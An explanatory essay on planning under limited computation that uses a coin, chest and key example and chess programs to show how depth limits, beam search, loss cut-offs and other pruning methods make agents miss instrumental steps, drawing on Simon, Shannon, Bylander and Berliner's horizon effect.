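# How Search Pruning Makes Resource-Limited Agents Miss the Best Available Action

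## The planning problem and the terms it needs

Planning means choosing what to do by working out where different sequences of actions would lead. People plan when they choose a route or play chess, and computer programs plan when they schedule deliveries or steer robots. In all but the smallest problems, there are far more possible sequences than a planner has the time or memory to examine, so it can examine only some of them. Computer scientists call this pruning, because they picture the possible sequences as a tree whose branches the planner cuts. The best plan may be on a branch that was cut. Pruning is especially likely to remove plans that start with an unrewarding step, such as going back for a key.

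An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a program. An agent is resource-limited if it has too little time, memory or computing power to examine every plan. Every agent is resource-limited in a sizable problem.

### States, actions and the search tree

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives the usual way to define a planning problem. A state holds all the information needed to predict what an action will do and to tell whether the agent has reached its goal. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of its location, the parcels it is carrying and the locations of the other parcels. An action (move, pick up, put down) turns one state into another. A plan is a sequence of actions starting from the current state, and it solves the problem if it ends in a goal state. The problem also needs a standard for which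 solutions are acceptable, which may be any solution, only the best one, or any within 10 per cent of the best.

Whoever describes the problem decides what goes into a state, which limits the possible plans before the search begins. The states for the textbook's robot omit battery level, on the assumption that it does not matter to the task. If the battery does run down, no search over those states will find a plan that begins with recharging.

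The search tree contains the action sequences open to an agent from its present state. That state is the root, and each available action is a branch leading to a new state with branches of its own. The branching factor is the number of actions available at each state, and the depth is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Pruning leaves part of this tree unexamined. Some pruning methods are provably harmless, while others risk missing the best action.

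### A coin, a chest and a key

The remaining terms are easier to define with an example. An agent stands in a room with a coin within reach. A chest stands behind a locked door, and the key lies nearby. Every action costs 1. Taking the coin gives a reward of 2, taking the chest gives a reward of 10, and either one ends the task. Getting the chest requires four actions: pick up the key, walk to the door, unlock it, and take the chest. The agent can also buy a replacement key, which costs 3 more than picking up the original.

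| Plan | Actions | Cost | Pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Pick up the key, walk, unlock, take the chest | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Replacement | Buy a key, walk, unlock, take the chest | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Coin | Take the coin | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The tree contains other sequences, but none has a higher total than the key plan. For example, the agent could pick up the key and then take the coin, for a total of 0.

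The totals are utilities, numbers that stand for how much the agent wants each result once it has counted the costs. Here the agent knows what every action will do. More often it does not, and then it has to weight each possible result by its probability. The expected utility of a plan is the sum of those weighted utilities:

EU(plan) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where each u is the utility of one possible result and each p is its probability. Suppose the agent suspects that the chest is empty and can find out only by opening it, after paying for all four actions. If it gives probability p to the chest being full, the key plan has an expected utility of 10p − 4. That beats the coin's 1 only when p is above one half. The replacement plan, at 10p − 7, needs p above 0.8.

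A utility maximiser is an agent that always takes an action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs. An action is worth as much as the best plan that starts with it, so when the chest is certainly full, picking up the key is worth 6, buying a replacement 3 and taking the coin 1. The utility maximiser picks up the key. If the original key were missing, it would buy the replacement, since 3 is more than 1, and it would do so at any surcharge below 5. The replacement being a worse deal than the original would not affect this choice, because the original would no longer be an option.

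This definition covers what the agent chooses, not how it reaches the choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophy textbook, stresses that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies acts, and that an agent may satisfy it through habit without computing anything. Someone who always pockets keys on sight would do perfectly well in the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that expected utility can represent an agent's preferences if they meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must not form a circle. No gamble may be infinitely better than another. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, must leave their order unchanged. None of these conditions covers the work of finding out what the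 gambles are.

Regret is the utility of the best available plan minus the utility of the plan chosen. When the key lies nearby, taking the coin has a regret of 5 and buying a replacement has a regret of 3. If the original key is gone, taking the coin has a regret of only 2.

### Steps that pay later, and guesses about what they are worth

Picking up the key costs 1 and gives the agent nothing it wants. It is worth doing only because of the chest. An action that is worth taking only for what it makes possible later is called an instrumental step. Walking to the door and unlocking it are also instrumental steps, so three of the four actions in the best plan have a cost and no reward of their own.

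An agent that follows every plan to its end will see what the key is for, but one that stops earlier has to guess. It guesses with an evaluation function, which quickly estimates how good the state is where the search stops. The mathematician Claude Shannon gave the classic example in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). His rough formula for a chess position counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, adds small corrections for things like weak pawns and mobility, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6,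 so White plays the first move.

Shannon also warned that such a formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White is briefly a queen ahead, and a program that applies the formula at that moment will badly misjudge the position. He wanted the search to continue until the position was quiet, with no such exchange in progress.

In the key example, the evaluation function must assign a value to the state where the agent holds the key and the door is still shut. The correct value is 7, which is the 10 in the chest minus 1 for each of the three remaining actions. A formula that counts only what the agent has gained so far would give 0.

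The economist Herbert Simon described the same difficulty in more general terms in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). When present choices affect later ones, a full solution requires a strategy for the whole sequence, which quickly becomes too much for the agent to compute. As a compromise, he suggested that the agent could give each choice two scores, one for its immediate payoff and one for the "position" in which it leaves the agent for the future. An instrumental step has no immediate payoff, so how an agent treats it depends on how well the agent judges positions.

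### Simon's agent of limited means

Simon made that suggestion as part of a wider attack on the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which course will serve them best. Simon found no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations when they face complex choices. He wanted to replace economic man with an agent whose rationality was compatible with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He developed the idea in a second paper in 1956, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the name "bounded rationality" to his 1957 writing.

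Simon's most useful definition for the study of pruning separates the set of all the alternatives open to an organism from the smaller set that it "considers". A utility maximiser chooses the best member of the full set, while a resource-limited agent can at most choose the best member of the set it considers. Even if it judges all of those plans correctly, its regret is the gap between the best plan overall and the best plan it considered. If an agent in the key example considers only the coin and the replacement key, it will buy the replacement, and improving its arithmetic will not help.

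Simon also dropped the search for the best alternative within the smaller set. His agent has an aspiration level, a standard for what counts as good enough, and takes the first alternative that meets it. In his example, a person selling a house receives offers one after another and regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable, without needing to know the best possible offer. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled naming this way of choosing "satisficing" and called search and satisficing the theory's two central concepts.

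Simon tried the approach on two middle-game chess positions. He estimated that each allowed about 10²⁴ legal variations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. By looking for a clearly winning line and checking the opponent's replies to it, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each position. On this account, the player looks for a good move and stops after finding one.

In the key example, a satisficer's choice depends on its aspiration level and the order in which it examines the options. If a total of 1 is good enough and it looks at the coin first, it takes the coin. If it requires at least 3, it may settle for the replacement key while the original lies nearby. Only an aspiration level above 3 guarantees that it will accept nothing but the key plan. The dependence on order makes its choice hard to predict. Simon acknowledged this difficulty, writing that when a chess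 player has several winning moves, there is no theory of which one the player will examine first.

Suppose now that the original key is missing and the agent wants at least 5. Nothing available meets that standard. Simon wrote that an agent in this position can lower its aspirations or consider more alternatives, and he called an agent that leans towards the latter more persistent. In the key example, an agent that only lowers its aspirations may end up with the coin without ever thinking of a replacement, which is worth 2 more. A more persistent agent has a chance of finding the replacement.

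Whether the agent that takes the coin is irrational depends partly on how the word is used. Simon noted that the economist Gary Becker applied it to any deviation from utility maximisation. *Bounded Rationality*, a definition from LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, instead treats bounded rationality as a kind of rationality, the best that an agent can do with limited resources and knowledge. The second usage seems more helpful for studying pruning because it allows us to ask whether a particular omission was a sensible way to save resources or a blunder.

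### Three reasons for taking the coin

An observer who sees an agent take the coin when the key is in plain view cannot tell from that alone whether anything went wrong or, if so, what.

The agent may have wrong beliefs. If it thinks the chest is full with probability 0.4, the key plan has an expected utility of 0 and the coin is the better choice. This agent may have examined every plan and compared them correctly. It counts as a utility maximiser because the definition uses the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

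The agent may instead have unusual goals. If it is a collector that values this particular coin at 8, taking the coin yields 7, which is more than it could get from the chest. An observer who thinks the choice is bad has assumed the wrong payoffs.

Or the agent may have failed to examine the best plan, which is the error that pruning produces. It believes that the chest is full, wants what is in it, and knows that keys open doors, but has never combined these into a plan. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives two everyday examples, a shopper who forgets to buy soap and a walker who keeps to the highway because the nicer route through the park does not come to mind. Buying the soap and walking through the park were both available, and both were better by the person's own beliefs and desires.

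Psychologists have built the distinction into models of how people interpret one another. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) distinguish mistaken plans from false beliefs, from temporary confusion about a goal (someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" has "paer" in mind), and from slips in carrying out a sound plan, such as dropping a block. Their example of a planning mistake is locking oneself out of the house after neglecting to bring the keys. They also used a maze puzzle in which each key works only once. The simulated agent plans a few steps at a time, guided by a distance measure that ignores doors. In one run, it uses its key on the first of two doors without collecting the other available keys, and gets stuck at the second.

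A wrong belief is harder to distinguish from an unexamined plan than these cases suggest. Most formal models of decision assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent could not overlook the key plan, because the plan follows from facts it already has about keys, doors and chests. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Hardly anyone would come up with 181 and 457, though the answer follows from arithmetic that most people know. One could describe the failure as a missing belief about the number, but for the study of planning it is more useful to ask whether the agent lacked a fact or had not worked out what followed from the facts it had. A rough test is to point the plan out. If the agent then changes its choice without learning anything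 new about the room, its beliefs about the room were probably not the problem.

Simon observed in his lecture that the classical theory lets one predict behaviour from an armchair, because a perfectly rational agent's behaviour follows from the shape of its environment. Predicting the agent in the key example would then require only the totals 6, 3 and 1. To predict or explain a resource-limited agent, one must also find out which plans it examined, and then decide whether to model it as a utility maximiser with a shorter list of plans or as something else.

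## Counting the search tree and choosing what to cut

The key example has so few plans that an agent could examine them all. This soon becomes impractical in larger problems, because each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of available actions. An agent that has b actions at each state and looks d steps ahead faces b^d sequences. Ten actions and ten steps give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, which a computer checking a million sequences a second would finish in under three hours. Twenty steps give 10²⁰, and the same computer would need about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

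Chess has a larger branching factor, which Shannon put at about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each side therefore gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. Looking only three moves ahead for each side means examining about 10⁹ positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a million positions a second.

The tree grows even faster when an action can have several outcomes, because the agent has to plan for each one. The tree then branches once for the action and again for the outcome. In *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains*, Dearden and Boutilier (1994) count mb branches at the first step for m actions with b outcomes each, m²b² at the second, and so on. With ten actions and two outcomes each, the three-hour search would take about four months.

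### What the complexity results prove

Planning can be fast even when the search tree is large. People find the shortest route on a map without listing every route, and other planning problems might have their own shortcuts. Showing that agents generally have to prune, and that they risk missing the best action when they do, therefore requires a result about every possible planning method.

The best-known result concerns STRIPS, an early and influential notation for planning problems. A STRIPS state is a list of conditions, each true or false, such as "the agent has the key" and "the door is unlocked". Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can work, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. With n conditions there are up to 2ⁿ states. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches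 the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

In his proof, Bylander translated each possible step of an arbitrary computer with limited memory into three STRIPS actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input. A fast planner for all STRIPS problems could therefore quickly solve any problem that a computer can solve with limited memory. The result holds even when no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. It also holds for deciding whether a plan with at most k steps exists, which is closer to the problem an agent faces when looking for the best plan.

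The main obstacle is time rather than memory. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a planner can guess a halfway state and check each half separately, dividing it in the same way. It never has to store more than about log N states at once. But the shortest plan may have almost 2ⁿ steps, and there may be 2ⁿ halfway states to try, so the search can take an enormous amount of time.

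Bylander's theorem rules out a fast general method for planning only if PSPACE problems lack fast solutions, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and Bylander mentions separate work showing that most STRIPS problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. Some restricted kinds are always easy, including problems whose actions have no preconditions and problems where each action changes a single condition and never requires a condition to be false. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, belongs to the second kind. The planner can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks it wants. That plan may be longer than necessary, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody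 has found a fast general method. An agent that accepts any working plan may therefore have an easy problem even when maximising utility is hard.

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) presents an algorithm for a planner whose only access to the problem is a simulator. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns a reward and a next state, drawn at random with the right probabilities. The algorithm tries each of the k available actions C times, then repeats this from every state it reaches, to a depth of H steps. Working backwards from the last step, it averages the sampled outcomes of each action and picks the action with the highest average.

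This takes on the order of (kC)^H computational steps. The numbers C and H depend on how accurate the answer must be, how large the rewards can be and how steeply the agent discounts later rewards, but not on the number of states, so the method works even when there are infinitely many. It can examine a vanishing fraction of the full tree and still choose a nearly optimal action. The tree shrinks only because the planner samples outcomes, since it still tries every action at every state it reaches. If each action has only one possible outcome, sampling doesn't make the tree any smaller. The guarantee also requires far too much computation to be practical as it stands. With rewards of at most 1, a discount of 10 per cent a step and a permitted error of 0.1, the planner would need more than a billion samples of each action and would have to look about a hundred steps ahead.

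Kearns and colleagues also proved that a planner with only a simulator cannot avoid needing a number of calls that grows exponentially with the horizon H, the number of steps that matter. Their proof uses a problem with two actions at each state and a single reward, placed at random at the end of one of the 2^H paths. Nothing along the paths indicates where the reward is, so the planner needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls to find it. At a discount of 10 per cent a step, a reward of 1 falls to about 0.01 after 44 steps. An agent that must account for differences that small has to look 44 steps ahead, and in this problem that means 2^44, or about 18 trillion, paths.

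The second proof depends on the planner having no clues. An agent that knows there is a chest behind a locked door can reason backwards from the chest to the key, which a planner with only a simulator cannot do. Bylander's theorem covers planners with a full description, but that description could still make most problems easy. Together, the two results support the claim that no known method can guarantee the best plan, or one close to it, in reasonable time for every problem. Whether a particular agent has to take risks depends on the problem it faces.

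### When examining everything is affordable

Many sequences of moves lead to the same state. A robot on a grid of 100 squares, with four possible moves, has 4²⁰ sequences of twenty moves, about a trillion, but it is always on one of 100 squares. The planner can work out the best final move from each square, use those results to find the best last two moves from each square, and so on back to the start. This method, called dynamic programming, finds the best plan exactly and takes 100 squares × 20 steps × 4 moves, or 8,000 small calculations. Kearns and colleagues note that if the agent can reach only N₀ states, merging the repeats shrinks their own tree to a size of about N₀ × H.

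Merging repeated positions helps less in board games. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured its effect on trees that efficient pruning had already shrunk. Merging cut the tree by a further factor of 4 in chess at a depth of nine moves and by a factor of 9 in checkers at a depth of fifteen, counting each side's moves separately. Moves in these games affect few squares, so playing them in a different order often gives the same position. Othello has fewer repeats because one move can change many squares.

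Dynamic programming becomes impractical when there are too many states. Suppose the robot must also keep track of 30 doors, each open or shut. There are now 100 × 2³⁰ states, more than 100 billion, and every additional door doubles the number. Dynamic programming avoids exponential growth in the number of steps, but its computation still grows exponentially with the number of facts the planner must track.

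Splitting the problem is the other main exception. Suppose a twenty-step task consists of two independent ten-step tasks, each with ten relevant actions at every step. Planning them together means checking at least 10²⁰ sequences, even if the agent has already decided which task to do first. Planning them separately means checking 2 × 10¹⁰, which takes less than six hours instead of three million years. If the twenty steps split into four independent five-step tasks, planning would take under half a second. This works only if the tasks are independent. If both need the same key or draw on the same money, the best plan for one may interfere with the other.

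### Safe cuts

A cut is safe if the planner has proved that at least one best plan remains in the tree. The simplest kind of safe cut is branch and bound. The planner computes an upper bound for one branch, a value that no plan on it can exceed, and a lower bound for another, a value that its best plan is sure to reach. In *Online POMDP Planning via Simplification*, Sztyglic and Indelman (2021) state that the planner can drop the first branch if its upper bound is below the second's lower bound.

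Suppose the agent in the key example knows that the key plan is worth 6 and is now considering buying a replacement. Buying costs 4. No reward in the room is larger than 10, and collecting one takes at least one more action, which subtracts another 1, so no plan that begins with buying can be worth more than 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. Since this is less than 6, the agent can drop the whole branch after looking at its first step. If it had examined only the coin, worth 1, before considering buying, it could not have dropped the branch. Branch and bound therefore saves the most computation when the planner finds a good plan early and has tight bounds. Sztyglic and Indelman get bounds with little computation by solving a simplified version of the problem, and refine them only until a single branch is left.

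Bounds also allow pruning when an action's outcome is uncertain. In an example from Dearden and Boutilier, no state can be worth more than 10. An action leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.7, and to two states the planner has not examined with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The action cannot be worth more than 3.5 + 1 + 2 = 6.5, so if the planner already has an action worth 7, it can ignore both unexamined states. A second type of cut uses the largest possible error of the evaluation function. If an action's estimated value is 4 and the estimate is never off by more than 1, its true value is at most 5, so it cannot beat the action worth 7.

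Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning to games. Edwards and Hart presented it in *The Alpha-Beta Heuristic* as a way to remove unneeded branches from a game's move tree. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions. White examines all three replies to the first move and finds that it guarantees +1. The first reply to the second move gives −7. Black could choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −7. The other two replies cannot raise that value, so White can skip them. If the first reply to the third move gives −6, White can skip two more. White then reaches the same decision after examining five positions as it would after examining all nine.

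In deeper trees, the program keeps two numbers, alpha for the score that one player has already secured and beta for the score to which the opponent can already hold that player. It stops examining a position once the score there can no longer fall between them. If it always looks at the best move first, the number of final positions it has to examine, for even d, is

b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1

which gives 5 for three moves and two steps, as above. For ten actions and ten steps, it gives 199,999 instead of ten billion.

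| Steps ahead (ten actions each) | All sequences | Time at a million a second | Alpha-beta at its best | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours | 199,999 | 0.2 seconds |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 hours |
| 40 | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ years | 2 × 10²⁰ | 6 million years |

Alpha-beta can at best roughly double the depth that a program reaches in a given time, but it saves nothing if the program keeps looking at bad moves first. Pearl's *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm* works out the average for trees whose final scores are random. On these trees, alpha-beta searches about a third deeper than an exhaustive search, as if each position had about five actions instead of ten. Real programs do better because they can guess which moves are good. Plaat and colleagues tested strong programs for chess, checkers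 and Othello. At positions where a cut occurred and the program had searched deeply, the first move it tried produced the cut more than 90 per cent of the time.

Alpha-beta chooses a move as good as the one a full search would choose with the same depth and evaluation function. If the depth is too small or the evaluation function is poor, both searches make the same mistake.

Alpha-beta also works only when there is an opponent. For an agent planning alone, the standard safe method is A*. Suppose the agent in the key example wants the lowest-cost way to get the chest. For each unfinished plan, A* adds the cost so far, g, to an estimate of the remaining cost, h, and always extends the plan with the lowest total, f = g + h. The estimate must be admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Counting each remaining action as 1 satisfies this. After picking up the key, g is 1 and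 h is 3, so f is 4. After buying a replacement, g is 4 and h is 3, so f is 7. A* follows the first plan to the chest, at a total cost of 4, and never extends the second.

Ruml's *Suboptimal Heuristic Search* outlines why this is safe. Until A* finishes, some unfinished plan is the start of a cheapest plan. Because h never exceeds the true remaining cost, that plan's f is no higher than the cost of the cheapest plan. A* always takes the plan with the lowest f, so it cannot accept a finished plan that costs more than the cheapest while this one is waiting.

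By the same logic, A* has to extend every unfinished plan whose f is below the cost of the best plan, since any of them might turn out to be cheaper. *How Good Is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) showed that in several common test problems, A* must examine exponentially many states even when its estimates are wrong by no more than a small constant. One of these problems is GRIPPER, in which a robot carries balls from one room to another. The balls can go in any order, so a huge number of half-finished plans look equally promising.

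Ruml concludes that optimal search is "provably impractical", which goes further than Helmert and Röger's result about general-purpose search on particular problems. Other methods can solve some of those problems quickly and exactly, and Helmert and Röger themselves suggest improving other parts of the search. Ruml replies that recognising interchangeable objects such as the balls only corrects a poor description of the problem. The disagreement matters little to an agent that must plan in unfamiliar situations, because it will not have a special method ready for each one.

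Zhang and Tokekar (2016), in *Non-Myopic Target Tracking Strategies for State-Dependent Noise*, simulated a robot choosing where to move to locate a target. They treated errors in its measurements as an opponent's moves, which let them use alpha-beta pruning. They also dropped any branch that put the robot in the same place as other branches but provably left it no better informed. Together, these cuts reduced the tree at depth 13 from 80.8 million nodes to 436,000 without losing the best strategy, but the smaller tree still grew exponentially with depth.

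### Risky cuts

Zhang and Tokekar then relaxed their rules. Their relaxed version of alpha-beta also drops branches that could beat the best strategy found so far, but only by a chosen margin or less. This is a risky cut because it can remove the best strategy, but the loss can never exceed the margin, a limit that most risky cuts lack.

In 1950, Shannon distinguished type A chess programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, from type B programs, which examine only selected moves, follow forcing lines further, and stop at quiet positions. He favoured type B, partly because of Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess masters thinking aloud. In one of them, a master chose a move after considering 16 variations and 44 positions. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs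 stronger. Most chess programs are now closer to type A but are still somewhat selective. Type A also carries risk, because stopping at a fixed depth cuts off the rest of each line.

With a **depth limit**, the agent stops searching after a set number of steps and applies its evaluation function. If ten actions are available at each step, stopping after five steps instead of ten reduces the number of sequences from 10 billion to 100,000. This assumes that the evaluation function accounts for what happens beyond the limit. Dearden and Boutilier warn that fixed-depth search tends to be greedy, and they rely on the evaluation function to correct this. Their agent also takes one action at a time, observes the result and then plans again, so it can discard outcomes that did not happen.

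In beam search, the agent extends all its unfinished plans by one step, keeps a fixed number of those that look best, and discards the rest. With ten actions, ten steps and a beam of 100, it scores 8,110 unfinished plans, and each further step adds 1,000. The number of plans scored therefore grows in proportion to depth, which no safe cut can achieve in general. But beam search relies on the strong assumption that the beginning of a best plan will look like one of the best 100 at every step, including the steps before it has earned any reward.

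An agent using a **loss cut-off** abandons a plan once its total cost, or any single loss, passes a set limit. The saving depends on how common large losses are. If half of the ten actions at each state trigger the cut-off, 10¹⁰ sequences become 5¹⁰, or about 10 million. The agent assumes that plans that start badly do not recover. The cut-off is safe if the limit is high enough that no later gain could make up for a cost above it. Branch and bound drops a costly plan only after checking that this is true.

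An agent can filter actions by deciding whether each one is worth examining before looking at where it leads. Considering three actions out of ten at each state leaves 3¹⁰ sequences, or 59,049. Shannon proposed a formula that would give high scores to checks, captures and attacks, medium scores to defensive moves and low scores to most others. The score a move needed would rise as the search went deeper. Filtering relies on useful actions being recognisable by their type or appearance. Shannon warned against eliminating moves that only look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, since taking it often leaves the opponent worse off.

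Filters can also apply to unfinished plans. Ruml describes a program that searches under a deadline. It estimates how many steps each plan still needs and drops those whose estimates are too high for the time left. If it runs out of plans before the deadline, it restores some of the ones it dropped, so a bad estimate does less harm, at least when there is time left.

**Sampling** means examining a random selection of branches. The risk depends on whether the agent samples outcomes or actions. Kearns and colleagues sample outcomes to estimate an average, and a modest error in the average may not change the agent's choice. An agent that samples whole sequences of actions is looking for the best one and may never draw it. A thousand random sequences out of 10¹⁰ have about a one in ten million chance of including a particular one. Sampling sequences makes sense if good sequences are common, or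 if the value of one sequence helps predict the value of similar ones that the agent can examine next.

**Commitment to an earlier plan.** The agent keeps a decision it has already made and considers only how to carry it out. If it has fixed the first five of ten steps, it compares 100,000 continuations instead of 10¹⁰ sequences. Similarly, Dearden and Boutilier's agent stores the action it chose in each state and repeats it when it returns to that state, without searching again. Commitment works well only if the earlier decision was good and nothing important has changed since. If the stored choice was wrong because the search was too shallow, the agent will repeat the mistake each time it returns, even when it has time to search further.

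## Tracing how a cut loses a necessary step

If an agent values plans correctly, a cut leads to a worse choice only if it removes every best plan. The agent then loses the difference between the best plan in the tree and the best plan it kept. An agent that misjudges the plans it kept may also fail to choose the best of them, which adds a further loss:

regret = [max U(all plans) − max U(plans kept)] + [max U(plans kept) − U(plan chosen)]

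Suppose the agent in the key example examines only the coin and the replacement key, and underrates the replacement so badly that it takes the coin. Its total regret is 5, of which 3 comes from leaving out the key plan and 2 from underrating the replacement.

Pinto and Fern (2017), in *Learning Partial Policies to Speedup MDP Tree Search*, study programs that filter actions. They point out that letting more actions through never lowers the value of the best plan found, because every earlier plan is still there. This depends on the agent valuing plans correctly, because a wider search can also add a poor plan that the agent overrates and chooses over a better one.

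Pinto and Fern use a more lenient measure of regret than the formula here. They compare a pruned search with a full search to the same depth, so a program that examines every three-step sequence has no regret even if the best plan takes four steps. They also count only the loss from the program's first action and assume that it acts optimally afterwards. An agent that picks up the key has therefore not yet made a mistake, even if it plans to take the coin next.

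### Four cuts in the key example

The table shows how four cuts affect the agent. In two cases, the original key is missing or further away than before.

| Cut | Original key | Agent's choice | Best plan | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit of three steps | Nearby | Coin (1) | Original key (6) | 5 |
| Beam of one, ranked by distance to the chest | Nearby | Replacement (3) | Original key (6) | 3 |
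| Loss cut-off at 3 | Missing | Coin (1) | Replacement (3) | 2 |
| Commitment to the original key | Five actions away | Original key (2) | Replacement (3) | 1 |

With the depth limit, the agent looks three steps ahead and scores each unfinished plan by what it has gained and lost so far. After three steps, the key plan has lost 3 and gained nothing, so it scores −3. The replacement plan scores −6. The coin scores 1, so the agent takes it. The chest's reward arrives on the fourth step, so a more valuable chest would not change these scores. If the chest were worth 1,000, the agent would still take the coin, with a regret of 995.

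The beam search saves finished plans and, at each step, keeps only the unfinished plan that leaves the agent closest to the chest. Suppose the key lies on the side of the room away from the door. Fetching it takes the agent further from the chest, while walking to the door brings it closer, so the agent drops the trip to the key at the first step. If it can buy a replacement at the door, it does so and ends up with 3 instead of 6. If it can't, it can only walk back to its starting point, where walking to the door is again the step that brings it closest to the chest. The search repeats these two steps until time runs out, and the agent takes the coin because that is its only finished plan.

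A beam of three would prevent this, since there are only three ways to begin other than taking the coin. But no fixed width is always enough, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. For a beam that keeps B plans, they give the agent B + 1 first actions that score 1 and lead to no reward, and one that scores 0 and leads to a reward. The useless actions fill the beam, so the agent immediately drops the only good plan, however large its reward.

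With the loss cut-off, the agent abandons any plan that includes a single loss of more than 3. The original key is missing and a replacement costs 4, so the agent doesn't buy one and takes the coin instead. It would have bought the replacement at a surcharge of 2, which makes the price exactly 3. It therefore chooses wrongly at surcharges between 2 and 5, where a utility maximiser would still buy. A limit of 8 would have been safe, because once a plan has lost 8, its total can be at most 10 − 8 − 1 = 1, which is no better than the coin.

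The result also depends on what the limit applies to. If the original key is nearby, an agent that limits the loss from any single action to 3 will fetch it, because each loss is only 1. An agent that limits the total loss to 3 will drop the key plan just before the chest, because the plan's losses add up to 4.

The committed agent considers only how to fetch its own key. Fetching it now takes five actions, and getting the chest takes three more, so the plan is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Buying a replacement is worth 3, but the agent never examines that option. The mistake is small and soon disappears. After one of the five actions, carrying on and buying a replacement are both worth 3, and after two, carrying on is better.

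### What makes a step easy to lose

In these cases, the agent loses a step because its benefit comes late, it causes a large early loss, it seems to lead away from the goal or it conflicts with an existing plan. How likely a step is to be lost depends on the kind of cut. The cut-off on single losses does not remove picking up the original key, but an agent with a three-step limit misses the benefit of doing so. The beam search keeps the option of buying a replacement at the door, because it does not take the agent away from the chest, but the loss cut-off removes it.

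Actions whose benefits come late often begin with a loss. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an extreme example from a game by a former world champion, in which White gives up the queen and forces checkmate nine moves later. The sequence takes 19 ply (moves by either player). The best programs of the time searched about five ply, so they would have found the loss of the queen and nothing to make up for it. A program with a loss cut-off might have rejected the move even if it could search to 19 ply. Berliner thought that nearly all chess masters would find the combination. Most of its moves leave few alternatives to consider, and the difficult part is thinking of the idea.

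Berliner also describes an endgame that White can win easily by taking the king round the edge of the board to attack Black's pawns. The program's evaluation function favours a king near the centre, so the program moves its king there. Any king move from there lowers the score, even along the winning route, and the program looks for the one that lowers it least. Berliner compares the program to a hill climber that always goes up and has no good move left once it reaches the top of the nearest hill.

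### The horizon effect

An agent with a depth limit may overlook a distant reward. Worse, it may give something up to push a loss beyond the limit, where the loss no longer affects the score. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this error the horizon effect. It arises because the search stops at a fixed depth and the evaluation function scores only what it can detect there.

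In one of Berliner's examples, a program playing White searches three ply and then checks whether any series of captures would change the balance of pieces. A Black pawn is attacking White's bishop. If the bishop retreats, Black can trap it by advancing another pawn, and will capture it soon afterwards. The program finds this loss, so it tries advancing a pawn to attack a Black knight instead. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop. This uses up the three ply, and no capture in the final position wins the bishop. The program therefore scores the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop.

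Black can still trap the bishop on the next move. On White's next turn, the program finds the same threat and looks for another way to delay it. It may now give up a rook for a bishop, a loss of 2 in Shannon's scoring, to "save" a bishop worth 3. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The same thing can happen without an opponent. Suppose an agent that looks three steps ahead has a bill of 5 due in three steps, and can pay 1 to postpone it by one step. Postponing moves the bill beyond the search limit, so the agent counts a cost of 1 instead of 5. One step later, the bill is again three steps away, and the agent pays another 1. After six steps, it has paid 6 and still owes 5.

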